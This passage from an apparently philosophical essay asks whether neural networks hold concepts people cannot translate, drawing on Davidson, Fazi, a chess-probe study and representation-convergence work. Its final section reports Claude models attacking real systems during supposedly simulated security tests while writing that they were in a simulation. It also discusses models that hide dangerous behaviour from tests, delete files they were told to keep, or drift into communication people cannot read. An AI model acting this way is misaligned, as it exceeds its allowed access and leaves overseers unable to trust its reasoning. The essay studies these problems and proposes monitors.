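This argument covers every possible way of sorting the states, and Pierucci and colleagues leave it to experiments to determine which of these distinctions models use. But the same counting argument also limits networks. One example of a finite description that Pierucci and colleagues give is "states in which the refusal direction exceeds threshold t". That standard is generous enough that a network's stored weights, with a note of where in the network to look, also count as a finite description of any distinction the network draws. So a network that a computer can store cannot draw a distinction that has no finite description.

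Computers store activations with limited precision, so real networks have only finitely many states. Pierucci and colleagues accept that, for these networks, the argument becomes one about the length of descriptions. Ten on-off neurons allow about 10<sup>308</sup> distinctions. An alphabet of 100 characters allows only about 10<sup>200</sup> texts of up to 100 characters, so fewer than one distinction in 10<sup>108</sup> has a description that short.

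Networks can't represent most distinctions either. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has 112 billion bits, so there are at most 2<sup>112 billion</sup> models of that design. If each neuron were either on or off, 300 of them would allow about 2<sup>2 × 10^90</sup> distinctions. Even if every possible model represented a trillion of these distinctions, almost all of them would be missing from every model.

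The same argument applies to brains. If we treat the possible states of a brain as infinite, they also allow more distinctions than there are descriptions. That is no reason to think other people have untranslatable concepts, so the argument gives us no special reason to think machines do.

Length can still be a serious barrier to understanding. The philosophical essay *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* describes a child who can play chess and can follow the justification for a claim that checkmate is possible in two moves. The child can't follow the one for four moves because it is too long, though it requires no new concepts. A machine's reasoning could be beyond us in the same way, even if we understood every concept in it.

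### Finding what we can name

Pierucci and colleagues also argue that the evidence so far is biased because researchers mostly look for concepts they can already name. To train a probe, for example, researchers need examples labelled with the property they want to find. Pierucci and colleagues compare the resulting lack of unfamiliar concepts with the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in such a large universe.

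Räz describes a similar problem with network dissection, a method that matches the parts of a picture that activate a neuron with labels from a fixed list. If the neuron's concept is not on the list, the method can't find it, and the best match will be a different concept.

Suppose researchers test a model for 500 human concepts and find 400 of them. This shows that the model shares many concepts with people, but not how many other concepts it has, because the test could only find human ones.

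Some methods look for a set of concepts that together keep all the information relevant to a model's predictions. Räz notes that these methods offer little control over whether the concepts make sense to people. Researchers could instead start with concepts that people understand and measure how much of the model's accuracy they recover. If they recovered nearly all of it, any concepts that people can't understand would matter little for that task.

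Researchers in other fields already find structure without human labels. Pierucci and colleagues mention TweetyBERT, a network that learned the notes, syllables and phrases of canary song from recordings alone. They also describe a learned map of smells that predicts how receptors, nerve cells and behaviour respond in distantly related species. These cases show that researchers can study structure before they can translate it, though translation may still succeed later.

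Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that activates on a deceptive promise, an unexpected chord at the end of a musical phrase, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes a program's result. People can see an overturned expectation in all of these, but the model might be grouping them by something more specific. To find out, researchers would need to check which overturned expectations don't activate the feature.

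Pierucci and colleagues also ask what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of mathematical proof. A network has a halfway point between any two sets of activations, but they accept that the point matters only if the model uses it. As with the garbled pictures of the simulated car, it may be a state the network never reaches by itself.

### Without shared experience

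Fazi (2020) argues in *Beyond Human* that some machine concepts may be impossible to translate because people and machines form abstractions differently. A person might recognise a handwritten zero as an upright oval, while a network finds complex patterns in numbers that represent pixel brightness. In Fazi's view, the network builds representations that no person could have formed. She argues that two parties can communicate an abstraction only if they share some experience, and that people and computers share none. If so, there might be nothing to translate when people try to explain a network. Freiesleben and König also question whether people will ever understand the concepts of such models.

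Fazi calls human and machine abstractions incommensurable, a term from Greek mathematics for two lengths with no common unit. The side and diagonal of a square are an example, because no unit fits into both a whole number of times. We can still compare them, since the diagonal is about 1.414 times as long as the side. Fazi thinks we can also compare human and machine thought, though she expects the comparisons always to be partial. She notes that the philosopher Thomas Kuhn thought people could understand a scientific term even if another theory had no equivalent for it.

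The network that learned to add modulo 113 is a problem for the stronger version of her argument. It had no senses and no human text to learn from, yet researchers could state its method exactly. Shared structure was enough for them to translate it without any shared experience. Language models have more in common with us because they learn from human writing. The handwritten zero shows that networks receive and process pictures differently from people, but people may still be able to describe what a network detects in them.

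### Could we recognise an alien concept?

The best-known philosophical argument against untranslatable concepts comes from Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973). He asks what could justify calling something a system of concepts if we could translate none of it.

An alien system might organise the world in its own way. Organising means arranging particular things, such as the shoes and shirts in a closet, so to say how the system does it, we would have to identify the things it groups together. For that, we would need concepts like our own.

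We might say instead that the system fits the world. Davidson thinks this only means that most of what it asserts is true, so an alien system would be "largely true but not translatable". He argues that we can't understand truth in another language independently of translation. When we say that the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white, for example, we have already translated it.

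Davidson then considers a partial failure of translation. If a friend sees a ketch and calls it a yawl, a similar type of sailing boat, the friend may have misidentified the boat or may use the word differently. We can decide only by assuming that the friend is right about most other things. Davidson concludes that no evidence can force us to say that a disagreement is about concepts rather than beliefs. The same problem arises when a network labels a shiny tube "airplane". The network may have made a mistake about airplanes, or it may have a different concept that usually applies to the same objects.

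Davidson's main argument is much stronger against a wholly alien system than against a few alien concepts. He accepts that local failures of translation make sense against a background of successful translation. Language models provide that background, since researchers have found representations of weekdays, months and rhymes in them.

Sankey (1990), in *In defence of untranslatability*, gives an example from the history of chemistry. Phlogiston theory's term "dephlogisticated air" has no translation in the oxygen theory that replaced it, although chemists sometimes used the term to refer to oxygen. Historians can explain the term in ordinary English, which includes more than the vocabulary of either theory. A machine concept could similarly be untranslatable into one set of terms but still translatable into some human language.

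Sankey also argues that understanding doesn't require translation. Children learn their first language without translating it into another, and adults can learn a second one by immersion. This weakens Davidson's argument, but it also makes it harder to show that a concept is alien. Researchers would have to show both that our language has no equivalent for the concept and that people could not learn it directly from examples.

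Davidson's evidence consists of the sentences that speakers accept as true. Researchers who study a network can also change a representation and measure what it does without translating it. This avoids much of his argument, but some of the difficulty remains. To test whether a representation can misrepresent something, researchers need a standard for telling when it is active in the wrong cases. If people had no words for what it represents, a second program could set that standard. Without any standard, researchers would know that the representation affects the model's behaviour, but they would have little reason to call it a concept.

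Davidson considers a case in which we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian ourselves. He replies that we would have to wonder whether the Saturnians were really translating it. People face the same question when one AI system explains another, but they can partly check the answer by testing whether the explanation predicts what the other system does. If it did, and nobody could follow it, we would have evidence of a concept that people had not translated, though the concept might just be too long for us rather than impossible to translate.

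Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that meaning and standards of correctness exist only on the human side of an exchange with a language model. If so, a model has no meanings of its own to translate. It could still use a distinction that people can't describe, whether or not we call it a meaning.

### A conjecture that people can understand

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call their conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence like a neural network. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Both forms apply only to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define.

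They compare the idea to the result that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory. Minds above some threshold might similarly be able to understand one another's explanations. They acknowledge that they offer no argument that the principle is true. Interpretability research can succeed only if at least the weak form is true, which gives researchers a reason to hope for it but is not evidence for it.

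The comparison has a gap, because simulating a system is easier than understanding it. A person could in principle work through a language model's calculations by hand. If the model uses 7 billion weights on each token, a person doing one multiplication every ten seconds would need about 2,200 years per token. Fazi points out that just going through a network's calculations would hardly count as meaningful understanding.

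It would also be hard to tell whether the weak form is true, because a concept that is rarely active can still matter a great deal. Suppose people can explain 99% of the variation in a model's activations. The other 1% might be noise, or it might include a concept that determines what the model does in an emergency.

### Do models and people end up with the same concepts?

Alien concepts would be less likely if all capable learners arrived at the same concepts. Huh and colleagues propose something similar for models. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that models approach a shared representation of reality. But after Gröger and colleagues adjusted for model size, the remaining agreement between models was mainly about which inputs are close neighbours.

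For example, two models could agree about neighbours but not about the overall arrangement. Both could place "piano" next to "organ" and "lion" next to "tiger", while one places musical instruments near animals and the other places them near furniture. The adjustment for size matters because some similarity measures give large models high scores even when the models have little in common. If two unrelated arrangements of a certain size would score 0.30, a score of 0.35 for two trained models of that size is only weak evidence of agreement.

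Even if all models shared a concept, people might not be able to interpret it. Image networks with different designs rely on some of the same fragile patterns, which people can't see. However, Pierucci and colleagues mention a hypothesis that features shared by many networks are especially likely to match responses in the human brain. If it is right, alien concepts are more likely to be found among features that appear in only one model, though those features are also more likely to be accidents of training.

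In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) compared a model's representations directly with human concepts. The model has 270 million weights and 18 layers, and plays standard chess at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. They tested for six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts, which are squares where a knight is hard to drive away. For standard chess, they used positions from a collection of 1,500 that experts had labelled.

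They also made a set of 240 positions from Chess960, a version of chess that starts with the back-row pieces shuffled. Players can't rely on memorised openings, but the strategic concepts still apply. The researchers trained several kinds of probe to recognise each concept from the model's activations. The table gives the accuracy of a simple probe, which uses a direction involving few activations, and of a small neural network that reads a whole layer. Both were trained on standard chess.

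| Concept | Simple probe, standard chess | Simple probe, Chess960 | Neural probe, standard chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 62.3% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 57.2% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 66.8% |

The simple probe was generally about 80 to 85% accurate in the early layers, but typically only 50 to 65% accurate by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the model's representations become increasingly alien as it works towards a move. They take the lower scores on Chess960 as evidence that the model learned familiar patterns more than abstract concepts.

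The results support only the weaker conclusion that human concepts are harder to detect with these probes in later layers. The later layers have to choose a move, so the model may discard information about the position once it has used it. The concepts may also be present in a form that the probes can't detect. The neural probe takes in about 81,000 numbers for each position, and its low scores suggest that it had too few examples to learn from. Even if a human concept has disappeared from a layer, that doesn't mean an alien one has replaced it.

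Lomasov and colleagues also cite work by Shani and colleagues showing that people and language models compress information differently. All concepts compress information, because a category such as "bird" leaves out most of the differences between its members. Räz describes a study of colour words that treated them as a compromise between describing colours accurately and keeping the system simple. The colour boundaries the study predicted closely matched those in several languages, which differed mainly in how many colour words they had.

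A model that makes a different compromise might use more categories than we do, or put the boundaries elsewhere. Its concepts could then be unfamiliar, but people can learn new boundaries, as English speakers do when they learn the two Russian words for blue. Shani and colleagues' finding is therefore better evidence for concepts people lack than for concepts they could never learn.

### Testing for dangers that people can name

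Researchers who test the safety of AI systems look for behaviour they can specify, such as deceiving people, seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Pierucci and colleagues worry that these categories may not cover every distinction that affects what a model does. A model could look cooperative in every test while its behaviour depended on a condition that nobody had thought to vary.

Suppose a model behaves dangerously only under some unknown condition, which occurs in one conversation in 10,000. If researchers test 1,000 typical conversations, the chance that they never meet the condition is

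0.9999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.90

or 90%. If a million people then each have one conversation with the model, about 100 of them will meet it. Researchers who knew the condition could have created it in every test.

This problem can arise without an alien concept, because the condition might be an ordinary phrase or a combination of familiar circumstances that nobody had tried. People can also recognise that an action is harmful without understanding what caused it. If a model deletes files it was told to keep, a test can detect the deletion whatever concept led to it, but it is difficult to predict when the model will do it again.

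A model's written reasoning may not help people translate its concepts. Pierucci and colleagues discuss incidents in 2026 in which Claude models reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be simulated. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it was not. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not reliably stop the attacks. Anthropic then cautioned against inferring what the model believed from its written reasoning alone. Pierucci and colleagues do not treat this behaviour as evidence of an alien concept, and a familiar one, such as a bias towards finishing the task, might explain it.

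They expect the risk to grow if developers train AI agents to cooperate with each other. They cite experiments by Lee, Cho and Kiela, in which agents that had learned human language drifted away from it when training rewarded them only for success at a shared task. Such training could also change the concepts behind the messages, because it would favour distinctions that are useful to other agents. But the messages may still refer to familiar things even if people can't read them.

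Given this evidence, safety researchers have good reason to look for unnamed influences on a model's behaviour, but little reason to assume that people could never understand them. Researchers could also use a representation before anyone has translated it. If it reliably became active before harmful actions, a monitor could detect it and stop the model.
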